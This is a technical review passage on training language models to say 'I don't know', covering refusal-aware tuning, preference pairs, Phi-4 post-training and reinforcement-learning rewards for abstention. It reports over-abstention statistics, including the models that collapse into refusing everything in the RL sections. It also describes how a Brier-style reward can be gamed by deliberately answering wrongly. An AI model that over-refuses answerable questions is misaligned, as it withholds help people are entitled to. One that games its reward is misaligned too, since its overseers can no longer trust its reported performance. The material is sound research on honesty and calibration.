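The trials differ in detail but follow a common procedure. Suppose the training set includes the question "Where did Hippolyte Le Bas die?", which comes from *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023). Le Bas was an obscure French architect who died in Paris.

1. **Ask the model each training question.** The developer collects one or more answers before any tuning. The model answers that Le Bas died in Lyon.
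2. **Label each question known or unknown.** The developer compares the model's answers with the reference answer. Lyon is not Paris, so this question counts as unknown.
3. **Rewrite the targets.** Known questions keep a correct answer. For the Le Bas question, the developer replaces "Paris" with "I do not know the answer".
4. **Fine-tune the model** on the known and unknown questions together.
5. **Test it on new questions**, such as where the tennis player Blaine Willenborg was born (Miami). The model should abstain unless it knows.

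In the actual trial, both questions were used for testing. A model with ordinary fine-tuning answered that Le Bas died in Lyon and that Willenborg was born in New York. The refusal-aware model replied that it was impossible to know where Le Bas died and that Willenborg's birthplace was not known.

These replies avoid a wrong answer but are still false, since plenty of people could look up both facts. Zhang and colleagues took 16 stock phrases from an earlier study of unanswerable questions, and nearly all of them mean that nobody has the answer, such as "There is no public information available." If the question is about an obscure but real person, such a reply could persuade a user to stop looking. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, avoided the problem with a template reply stating that the question is beyond the model's own knowledge.

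### Which questions count as known

The label in step 2 depends on how many times the developer asks each question and how many answers must be right for the question to count as known. Zhang and colleagues asked once. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, asked ten times and counted a question as known if at least one answer was right (a cut-off of 0.1). Cheng and colleagues also asked ten times but required all ten answers to be right (a cut-off of 1.0).

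The table shows how often each rule would label a question known if a model had a fixed chance of answering it correctly each time.

| Chance of a right answer on each try | One try | Ten tries, at least one right | Ten tries, all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | almost never |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | almost always | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | almost always | 90% |

A blind guess among ten equally likely answers has a 10% chance of being right. The lenient rule would label such a question known about two times in three, and the training data would then teach the model to keep guessing. The strict rule would label as unknown about two thirds of the questions that the model gets right 90% of the time. More samples make both errors more common, and with twenty samples each error rate rises to 88%.

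Developers who choose a cut-off are deciding how bad an error is, whether or not they think of it that way, because the cut-off has the same role as the error penalty in the theory of grading. Under that theory's answering rule, a cut-off of 0.1 corresponds to a penalty of about 0.11 points and a cut-off of 0.9 to a penalty of 9 points. No finite penalty would justify a cut-off of 1.0.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a way of labeling questions that needs no reference answers. They asked the model each question ten times and labeled the half with the most varied answers as uncertain. This gave somewhat better results on factual questions and mixed results on exam questions. The method marks half the questions as uncertain however much the model knows, and it would treat any wrong answer that the model repeats consistently as certain, which is a problem because tuned models often repeat wrong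 answers.

### Replacing the answer or flagging it

R-Tuning has two versions. The replacement version follows the steps above. In the main version, the developer keeps the correct answer for every question, including the unknown ones, and adds a follow-up asking whether the model is sure. The target ends in "I am sure" for known questions and "I am unsure" for unknown ones.

The main version of refusal-aware tuning teaches a model to flag its guesses instead of withholding them. Zhang and colleagues preferred it because it uses every correct answer in the data and lets them rank answers by confidence. However, it also trains the model on answers the model had no way to know, and in later experiments this kind of training encouraged guessing.

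The researchers fine-tuned three base models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, the larger two from Meta's first LLaMA series. One source of questions was ParaRel, a set of simple facts such as which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of. They trained on 15 of its 31 domains and kept the other 16 for testing. They evaluated the main version of refusal-aware tuning by average precision, which is high when a model's right answers rank above its wrong ones in confidence. On the 15 training domains, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 94.4 with refusal-aware tuning and 94.0 with ordinary fine-tuning. On the 16 new domains, the scores were 77.3 and 64.1, but the 7-billion-parameter model did worse with refusal-aware tuning (74.6) than with ordinary fine-tuning (78.1).

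The replacement version matches abstention more closely. The figures below give the 13-billion-parameter model's results on ParaRel as shares of all questions, calculated from the attempt rates and accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar domains, ordinary fine-tuning | 66.5% | 33.5% | 0% |
| Familiar domains, replacement | 38.3% | 5.7% | 56.0% |
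| New domains, ordinary fine-tuning | 41.8% | 58.2% | 0% |
| New domains, replacement | 23.0% | 7.2% | 69.8% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise accuracy on the questions the tuned model answered, which rose to 87% on familiar domains and 76% on new ones. These were clearly questions the model was already more likely to get right, since on familiar domains the untuned model got 78.5% of them right, compared with 41.5% of all questions.

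Accuracy on attempted questions does not account for the correct answers lost when a model abstains. On familiar domains, the refusal-tuned model attempted 44% of the questions, while the ordinarily fine-tuned model answered 66.5% correctly. The refusal-tuned model must therefore have abstained on at least a third of the questions that the ordinary model got right, although some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses. With a penalty of L points per error, refusal-aware tuning scores better on familiar domains only if L is above about 1. On new domains, where the ordinary model made many more errors, a penalty of 0.37 is enough.

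Results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, were much weaker. The 7-billion-parameter model attempted only 10% of the questions from familiar subjects and got 46% of those right. The smallest model attempted 6% and got 22% of those right, no better than random guessing among the four options.

### Scoring both kinds of mistake

Yang and colleagues proposed two scores that keep these costs visible. Both compare a model's replies before and after tuning.

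- **Prudence** covers the questions that the model answered correctly neither before nor after tuning. It is the share of these on which the tuned model abstains.
- **Over-conservativeness** covers the questions that the model answered correctly before tuning. It is the share of these on which the tuned model abstains, so it measures over-abstention.

Their overall honesty score is the average of prudence and 100% minus over-conservativeness. A model that always or never abstains scores 50%, so only a model that separates the two groups of questions can do better.

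They used the chat version of Llama 2 13B and 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, half of which the model had answered correctly, and compared several ways of writing the training targets. The simplest, called Absolute, uses the 0.1 cut-off and replaces the answers to unknown questions with an apology for not being able to answer. A second method also starts each known answer with a phrase that reflects how often the model got it right, from "I'm really not sure about this, but" to "I'm absolutely certain that". A third uses no cut-off. It trains on all ten sampled replies and replaces only the wrong ones, so a question that the model gets right nine times out of ten contributes nine answers and one abstention.

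| Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 71.5% |
| Prompt that permits abstention | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Absolute | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence phrases | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| All ten samples | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

The Absolute method beat the prompt on every measure, but the model still guessed on about half of the questions it couldn't answer. Training with confidence phrases did better with almost no loss of accuracy, which suggests that a model learns more from a graded signal than from a yes-or-no label. The phrases also let the model state its confidence when it guesses, but Yang and colleagues did not check whether that confidence matched its accuracy.

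Tuning hardly affected performance on other tasks. On 1,320 requests such as summarising and creative writing, GPT-4 rated the model 8.62 out of 10 before tuning and 8.61 after tuning with confidence phrases. The same prompt, telling the model that it may decline, appeared in both training and the knowledge tests, so none of these results show how often the model would abstain if a user didn't offer that option.

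### Fine-tuning compared with preference pairs

Cheng and colleagues compared several training methods on the same test. They built an "Idk" ("I don't know") data set by labelling TriviaQA questions with the strict ten-out-of-ten rule for the chat version of Llama 2 7B. It had about 79,000 training questions and 11,313 test questions, of which the model knew 45%.

To build preference pairs, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on half of the training data and then sampled its replies to the other half. For questions the model knew, the preferred reply was a correct answer and the rejected one was an abstention. For questions it didn't know, the preferred reply was an abstention and the rejected one was its own wrong answer. Because abstention is preferred only when the model doesn't know the answer, the pairs can teach it when to abstain.

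The researchers used the preference pairs for DPO and to train a reward model. In one method, the reward model picked the best of ten sampled replies, and in another it provided the reward for RLHF. Their main measure, the truthful rate, is the share of questions that the model either answers correctly or abstains on when it doesn't know the answer.

| Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA | Right answers | Abstentions on unknown questions | Truthful rate |
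|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstain (calculated) | 0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Prompt that asks for abstention | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% |
| DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% |
| Best of ten | 38.4% | 40.6% | 79.0% |
| RLHF | 35.9% | 40.6% | 76.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model very cautious. It answered only 6% of the questions wrongly, but it abstained on 43% of those it had previously answered correctly in all ten tries. DPO recovered almost 11 points of right answers and lost fewer than 8 points of justified abstentions. The 2024 survey by Wen and colleagues reports similar results from another team, which also found that LoRA caused less over-abstention than training every weight.

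DPO alone sometimes left the model unable to produce the abstention template properly, and the truthful rate was 66.1%. Adding a small amount of the ordinary fine-tuning loss raised the rate to 77.9%.

The labels also have to fit the model. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on labels made for two other 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Baichuan 2, it abstained on many more questions it could answer, and the truthful rate fell to 69% and 62%. Those labels also marked more questions as unknown, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using another model's labels from the effect of training on more abstentions.

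### Microsoft's recipe for Phi-4

Microsoft used the method in post-training Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion parameters released in December 2024. Before this step, Phi-4 almost never responded that it did not know an answer. When asked for the 297th-ranked tennis player in the world, it would make up a plausible name.

Microsoft's team started from trivia questions, including those in TriviaQA, and ran Phi-4 several times on each to estimate its chance of being right. For each question, GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, then wrote a correct answer, an abstention, a nonsensical variant of the question, and an abstention for the variant. For example, it might turn a question about when Amelia Earhart crossed the Atlantic into one about an unknown Edgar Greenwood. The team told GPT-4o to choose names that sounded real and did not resemble the original name.

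The fine-tuning data paired each question with the correct answer if Phi-4 usually got it right, and with an abstention if Phi-4 usually got it wrong. Every nonsensical variant was paired with an abstention. In the preference data, a correct answer ranked above an abstention if Phi-4 was sometimes right, and an abstention ranked above a wrong answer if it was sometimes wrong. A question that Phi-4 got right half the time produced both kinds of pair, so it did not have to be put in one group. The preference pairs used only the first five tokens of each reply.

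This data and safety examples together made up about 1% of the pairs in Phi-4's first round of DPO and 5% in the second.

Phi-4 attempted fewer SimpleQA questions as post-training went on, and its combined score fell from 3.7 after supervised fine-tuning to 3.0 in the finished model. The base model had also scored higher than the finished one. Microsoft accepted the lower score because it judged the later behaviour better for users.

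A little algebra shows why the score fell. If c is the share of all questions answered correctly and a is the attempt rate, SimpleQA's harmonic mean simplifies to

combined score = 2c/(1 + a)

Cutting the attempt rate from 100% to nearly zero can at most double the score for a given c, so a model that loses half its right answers in the process can't come out ahead, however many errors it avoids. Microsoft gives the example of a model that goes from 6% right and 94% wrong to 3% right, 3% wrong and 94% abstentions. Its combined score drops from 6 to about 5.7, even though it makes 91 fewer errors per hundred questions. With an error penalty L above about 0.03, the model would score higher after the change.

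Phi-4's SimpleQA score therefore can't show whether its refusal-aware tuning worked, and the rise in abstentions is only partial evidence that it did. Small models get so few SimpleQA questions right that a model could abstain on nearly all of them without distinguishing what it knows from what it doesn't. The tuning also left a problem close to the one it targeted. Microsoft lists among Phi-4's weaknesses that the model sometimes answers "Who is X?" with an invented biography when X is a plausible name.

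### Does the skill carry over to new subjects?

No model can be trained on every subject, so the value of refusal-aware tuning depends on how well it carries over to questions outside the training set. Zhang and colleagues called abstention a "meta-skill" that does not depend on a particular task. Their main evidence was that a model tuned on a mixture of five data sets also ranked its answers better on a sixth. An appendix to *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports that tuning for abstention carries over poorly to other domains and models. A survey by Wen and colleagues contrasted the two findings but did not resolve the disagreement.

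Feng and colleagues tuned ChatGPT on questions set aside from each test, replacing its wrong answers with abstentions. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test, the tuned model made the right choice between answering and abstaining 75% of the time, more often than any rival method. But they objected that such methods need sample questions from the subject at hand. They preferred to have other models criticise or challenge each answer, which needs no samples and beat 11 existing methods in 9 of 12 comparisons.

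Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of "carry over". On a new subject, a tuned model may keep abstaining, or it may keep distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. The early trials give much stronger evidence that abstaining carries over than that this ability does.

Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuned model abstained on 98% of questions about invented entities, compared with 92% for prompting alone. They also tested Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, where the model knew only 25% of the answers by the strict rule. The trained models had truthful rates of 65% to 72% there, compared with 61% for prompting. Always abstaining would have scored 75%, higher than any of these methods.

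Yang and colleagues tested their models on a similar set of searches. The prudence of the model trained on all ten samples fell only slightly, from 68% to 65%, but its over-conservativeness rose from 16% to 24%. They also asked 1,000 questions about who wrote a scientific paper published after the model's training. The Absolute model abstained on only 34% and presumably invented authors for the rest, while the other two kinds of target brought abstention to between 80% and 87%. These papers are real and obscure, but the model could not have known any of them, so the test does not measure over-abstention.

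Abstention learned on open questions hardly carried over to multiple-choice ones. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the prudence of the model with confidence phrases fell to 3%. Adding 284 MMLU examples to the 8,000 training questions raised the all-samples model's prudence from 10% to 79%, but the model then abstained on 45% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

In *Know the Unknown*, Li, Tang and Yang (2024) trained models to decline when a supplied passage did not contain the answer, and found that the models also hallucinated less on general questions. However, the first stage of training made models less willing to answer questions that the passage did settle, and further training on ordinary question-answering data weakened their ability to decline. Li and colleagues needed a second stage, which trained the models to follow every instruction in the prompt, to correct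 both problems.

Newer studies have not settled the disagreement. *When Silence Is Golden* trained small models to abstain on TimeQA, whose questions have answers that change over time, and found that the ability was hard to transfer to other kinds of question. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports a better result for a three-billion-parameter model trained with rewards instead of example answers. The model's abstention carried over to PopQA questions about obscure subjects, while it abstained very little on MMLU. The two studies differ in training data, model and method, so comparing them can't show which of these caused the different results.

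 In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), reinforcement learning also made the models overconfident.

The effect of tuning also depends on the starting model. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) applied the same training methods to three models that answer questions about images. Supervised fine-tuning raised the refusal rate to at least 84% in all three. DPO raised it to 89% in one model but left it at 40% and 31% in the other two. Some replies both refused and answered, so a high refusal rate did not mean that the models always withheld an answer. The questions tested missing visual evidence rather than obscure facts, but the results support Feng and colleagues' warning that a training recipe tuned on one model may not suit another.

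Researchers still know little about which training examples lead models to abstain. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) treats weak generalisation as an established problem and traces abstention to individual fine-tuning examples. It compares the effects of deleting an influential example, giving it more weight and rewriting its response.

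## Reinforcement learning trials that score "I don't know"

Developers who use reinforcement learning to teach abstention have to decide how many points "I don't know" should earn. They usually start with accuracy-only grading, which gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

Most recent trials use GRPO, an algorithm that samples several replies to the same question, then makes those scoring above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0. If a model replies eight times to a question about a minor author's birthplace and gives one right answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions, the average score is 0.125. The right answer is 0.875 above the average and each of the other seven replies is 0.125 below it. These differences add up to +0.375 for the five answers and −0.375 for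 the three abstentions, so training favours answering even though four of the five answers were wrong. If the group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, every reply scores zero and the model learns nothing from it. An abstention never scores above the average under this reward, so no group can push the model towards abstaining.

### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this reward affects abstention. They trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They compared each model's replies to unanswerable questions before and after training.

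Abstention fell in all four models, in some cases by more than 80%. The instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B abstained on 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. The researchers call this loss the hallucination tax. The drop is much larger than the point or two that Tülu 3 lost at its reinforcement learning stage.

To fix this, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, which OpenAI's o3-mini made by altering real problems. In one, the model must find which number was erased from a list of consecutive numbers without being told where the list starts. The model earned 1 point for abstaining on an altered problem.

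| Model | Unanswerable word problems: ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable | Unanswerable general questions: ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The figures are the percentage of questions on which the model abstained. The smallest model did not abstain reliably until 30% of the problems in its training mixture were unanswerable. Accuracy on solvable maths problems mostly fell by 5 points or less, but by up to 10 on one small set of contest problems.

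The remedy teaches a narrower skill than one might infer from these numbers, because it rewards abstaining only when a problem has no solution. When a problem is solvable but too hard for the model, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Questions about real obscure entities do have answers, so this reward would still favour guessing about the minor author.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, partly because models trained to abstain on maths problems also abstained on general questions. But nobody can answer those general questions, such as where all aliens are located. The five sets of answerable questions were all mathematical, so the trial didn't measure how often a model that abstains on 99% of unanswerable general questions would also abstain on ones it could have answered. The training data could also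 encourage models to abstain too often. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's problems by hand and found that about 13% were not properly unanswerable.

### Giving abstention its own score

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. With the same eight replies about the minor author, the average is now −0.375. Each abstention scores 0.375 above that average and each wrong answer 0.625 below it. In total, the abstentions gain 1.125 and the answers, right and wrong together, lose the same amount. Abstentions score above the average whenever the group has more wrong answers than right ones, which matches the 50% answering threshold for an error penalty of 1.

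They trained two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model's average results without documents. The last column is the remainder.

| Llama 3.1 8B, no documents | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
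| Refusal-aware tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstentions score the same as errors | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, three scores | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

With three scores, the model gave about one fewer right answer and 33 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions. Refusal-aware tuning produced a similar number of abstentions but far fewer right answers. The other model, Qwen 2.5 7B, became more cautious, abstaining on about 68% of questions. Its right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6% and its wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9%.

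The paper's headline result, a fall in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, comes from one question set with documents supplied. The results without documents better show how a model handles obscure names when it can't look anything up. But their average obscures a poor result on MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, where the trained Llama model got 8.2% right and 16.0% wrong. It would have scored higher there by never answering.

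Before any training, the Llama model had some ability to tell when it was unsure. Wei, Yang and colleagues sampled many replies and took the most common one. As they drew more samples, errors fell, and right answers and abstentions both rose. After ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with two scores, this method produced almost no abstentions.

### Changing the reward for abstaining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) fixed the reward at 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. Their main test used four-option questions from medical entrance exams, with "I Don't Know" added as a fifth option. They instructed the model to answer only if certain. If abstaining earns r points, answering earns more on average than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2, which gives the thresholds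 below.

| Reward for abstaining | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen 3 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78% | 55.7 / 27 / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48 / 10.3 / 41% |

Granite, an IBM model with 2 billion parameters, went from never abstaining to always abstaining. At a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, never abstaining is the right policy, because a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right. Qwen 3, with 4 billion parameters, changed gradually. At a reward of 0.3, it abstained on 41% of questions and answered 10.3% incorrectly, while the untrained model answered 32.5% incorrectly on the four-option version.

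The fairer comparison is with the untrained Qwen model offered the fifth option, which got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong. Training removed about 17 wrong answers and about 17 right ones per hundred questions, so the two versions score almost the same if each wrong answer loses one point. Qwen improved only when scored with the reward used to train it. The test had about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

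The method failed to teach abstention on open-ended maths problems. Before training, the Granite model abstained on only 0.03% of them, and GRPO can reinforce only replies that the model produces. With eight replies per problem, about one problem in 400 would get an abstention. After training with a reward of −0.25, the model never abstained, although its accuracy rose from 46% to 66%.

Jha and colleagues avoided this by first fine-tuning Granite to abstain on a random 30% of problems. After reinforcement learning, that version abstained on 39% of the maths problems and got 35% right and 26% wrong. Per hundred problems, it gave 8 fewer wrong answers and 31 fewer right answers than the version that never abstained. A version fine-tuned to abstain only on the problems it had got wrong did even worse, with 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong. The researchers blame the high share of abstentions in that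 data, about 60%, and say the model could not recover from it.

The medical results are a poor guide to questions about obscure people, because a blind guess at an author's birthplace is almost always wrong and there is no fifth option to show the model that it can abstain. The open maths problems are more like such questions in this respect, and there the model had to learn to abstain in some other way before the reward could have any effect.

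### The point where a model stops answering

The answering threshold applies to each question separately, so a well-trained model should abstain on hard questions and answer easy ones. Granite abstained on everything instead. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, explain this with a single threshold for the whole training set. If the model is right on a share p of the questions it answers before training, it should tip towards constant abstention when the error penalty exceeds

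p/(1 − p)

They tested this on school maths problems with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, in runs of 100 steps each. A right answer earned 1 point and an abstention 0. The model was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered, so the tipping penalty was 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34.

| Error penalty | Multiple of the tipping penalty | Accuracy at which answering pays | Share of new problems on which the model abstained |
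|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | ¼ | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, the model abstained even on every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Bottman and Oblomkov describe training as a race between improving and giving up. At 1.25 times the tipping penalty, the simple rule predicts collapse, but the model kept answering. Its maths accuracy rose during training and within 40 steps had passed the 75% above which answering scores better on average than abstaining. At four times the tipping penalty, it needed 90%, but had reached only 77% in one run and 80% in the other when it stopped answering, between steps 40 and 80.

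Their evidence that improvement determines whether a run collapses comes from a logic task with the same structure, in which the safe option was an unproved claim. They compared runs that rewarded only correct work with runs that gave rewards at random, at the model's starting success rate, so that improving did not increase the reward. In nine matched pairs below the tipping point, all nine random-reward runs collapsed, while five of the runs that rewarded correct work survived and two were undecided. They did not run the random-reward control for abstention.

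Training had little effect on which problems the model skipped. With penalties below the tipping point, the model still answered most of the problems it should have skipped under the answering threshold. With the highest penalty, it skipped the easy problems too. An update on one problem changes how readily the model answers in general, and this can outweigh what the model learns about individual problems.

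The tipping rule also fits the medical sweep. Granite got 46.8% of the questions right when it had to answer. That is above the rule's 37.5% threshold at an abstention reward of −0.25 but below the 50% threshold at a reward of 0, and its abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% between those two settings. Qwen got 67.5% right, just above the 65% threshold at the highest reward, and didn't collapse into abstention.

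Obscure entities make the problem harder. If a model is right on 20% of its answers about little-known people, abstaining scores better on average once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 0.25. TruthRL's three scores amount to a penalty of 1, so training would start well above that threshold. The model may also struggle to improve its accuracy fast enough to make answering worthwhile. Practice can improve arithmetic and probably help a model recall facts it has stored, but it cannot supply a birthplace that the training text never contained.

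### Why a silent model stays silent

A developer might try to avoid collapse by mixing obscure questions with easier ones. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*. They combined TriviaQA and PopQA questions that Qwen 2.5 1.5B usually got right with ones it usually got wrong, in proportions that made answering everything a losing policy. The first token of each reply had to either begin an answer or signal a refusal, so the researchers could measure the exact probability of answering.

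They then tracked the model on 500 new questions on which it was highly accurate. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run that differed only in having no rewards on the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, so the rewards on the hard questions had caused the drop on the easy ones.

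Che and colleagues explain why a model that almost never answers doesn't recover. If q is its probability of answering, every reward signal that could change q is multiplied by q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when q is 50% and about 0.00001 when q is 0.001%. Such a model rarely produces an answer, so it rarely receives the higher reward that answering would earn.

Developers often add a KL term, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, to prevent this kind of runaway change. Its pull on q, the probability of answering, is multiplied by the same factor as the reward signal, so it also weakens as q approaches zero. For a model that began by answering 90% of the time, the pull is about 4,000 times weaker when q is 0.001% than when it is 50%. In the collapsed 1.5-billion-parameter model, the reward signal measured zero, compared with 108 in the control run, and the KL term's pull was less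 than a billionth.

The collapse can also look like progress to a developer who tracks only the average score. A model that answers everything and is mostly wrong has a negative average, which rises towards zero as the model stops answering.

Standard GRPO adds another distortion because it divides each reply's advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in its group. In a group of eight with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's advantage is −√7, or about −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. When answers are this rare, every penalty has the same effect as a penalty of 1. A developer who sets a penalty of 4.5, expecting the model to answer only when it is at least 82% sure, would then be training it to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

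In a single run, a larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had almost stopped answering by step 10. It began answering again after about 6,000 more steps, but its average probability of answering recovered only to 0.65.

The repair Che and colleagues propose is to remove abstention from training altogether. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reward is

α × (1 if right, otherwise 0) + 1 − (Y − c)²

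where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how well stated confidence matches results. After training, the developer chooses a threshold and the chatbot says "I don't know" whenever c falls below it. The developer can then change the error penalty without retraining the model.

The weight α has to be greater than 1. With α at zero, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 confidence averages 0.79 points, but it could score a full point by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence. With α at 2, the honest attempt averages 1.39 points and the deliberate error still scores 1.

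With this reward, the small model's coverage of the questions it was good at rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. The researchers used a simple classifier to read confidence from the model's internal activity, so they have not shown that a model would report it reliably in words. They tested only Qwen 2.5 models and built the mixture to meet the conditions for collapse. Of the reinforcement learning trials, this is still the most relevant to obscure entities, because PopQA includes many of them and the questions depend on memory.

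TruthRL did not collapse, and Che and colleagues offer two reasons. Its penalty of 1 is the only penalty that GRPO's division leaves unchanged, and its training questions may have been easy enough that answering all of them gained points. The second reason is doubtful for the runs without documents. In that setting, the untrained Llama model got 32.1% of the test questions right and 53.1% wrong, so answering everything would have lost points if the training questions were similar. The theory covers simplified models and doesn't yet predict exactly when an ordinary language model will collapse.

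### Rewards that depend on what the model knows

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that the same three scores failed on factual questions. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the model abstained more and gave fewer correct answers in the early steps at every batch size they tried. With 64 questions per step, it soon abstained on everything. They traced this to groups that contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answer. These were the most common of the groups that affect abstention, and in them abstaining always scored higher than answering.

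KARL's remedy bases the reward for abstaining on the group of replies to a question. An error always scores −1. If at least one reply is right, the model presumably can answer the question, so abstaining also scores −1. If none is right, abstaining scores 1. Because the rewards depend on the model's current replies, the developer doesn't have to label questions as known or unknown before training, and the questions treated as known change as the model improves.

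In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use accuracy-only grading, which ignores groups without a right answer and so encourages the model to try. The other half use KARL's reward, so that the model still abstains sometimes. In the second stage, all the questions use KARL's reward. When the first stage used only accuracy-only grading, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, since the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. With KARL's reward alone from the start, the model gave 36.0% right answers, about 7 points fewer than with the mixture.

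| Natural Questions | Llama 3.1 8B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen 2.5 7B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0% | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5% |
| Refusal-aware tuning | 24.8 / 18.4 / 56.8% | 9.3 / 3.3 / 87.4% |
| Accuracy-only reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0% | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0% |
| Three fixed scores | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6% | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6% | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5% |

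KARL raised the number of right answers in both models and cut errors sharply, but which method scores highest depends on the penalty for errors. For Llama, the accuracy-only model scores highest when the penalty is below about 0.5, KARL between 0.5 and 1.5, and the model with three fixed scores above 1.5. For Qwen, KARL scores highest between roughly 0.3 and 0.75. At a penalty of 1, Qwen scores 6.8 points with the fixed scores and 2.1 with KARL.

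Accuracy-only reward raised Llama's right answers by almost 18 points on new questions and by 10 points on biomedical questions that it had not trained on. Some of this gain may come from better recall of facts the model had already stored. Rewarding abstention from the first step can lose the gain, which is the reason for KARL's first stage.

Like the lenient cut-off in refusal-aware tuning, KARL's test of knowledge counts a lucky guess as knowledge. One lucky guess makes the reward penalize every abstention in the group. This may partly explain why models trained with KARL make more errors than models trained with fixed scores. The test should work better for facts with hundreds of possible answers, such as birthdays, because lucky guesses are rare.

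Qwen 2.5 7B's results with the three fixed scores also differ between the two papers. In TruthRL, without documents, it got 23.5% of Natural Questions right and 25.0% wrong. In Gao and colleagues' version, it got 11.9% right and 5.1% wrong. The untrained models' results differ too, so the two teams probably used different prompts. Training details such as batch size may account for some of the remaining difference. The three scores alone are not enough to predict how often a model trained this way will abstain.

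### Abstention that depends on the instruction

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models 1 point for a right answer, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so guessing had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeded 10%. They trained two open models on a mixture of trivia, maths and longer questions, and a quarter of the maths problems were unanswerable.

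On SimpleQA, whose questions are often obscure, Qwen 3 4B's right answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8% and its wrong ones from 70.6% to 13.0%. On TriviaQA, its right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4% and its wrong ones fell from 65.9% to 28.9%. As with Phi-4, the fall in SimpleQA errors can't show whether the model abstains on the right questions. In a test that asks for biographies, the model declined about 30% of requests instead of writing unsupported claims.

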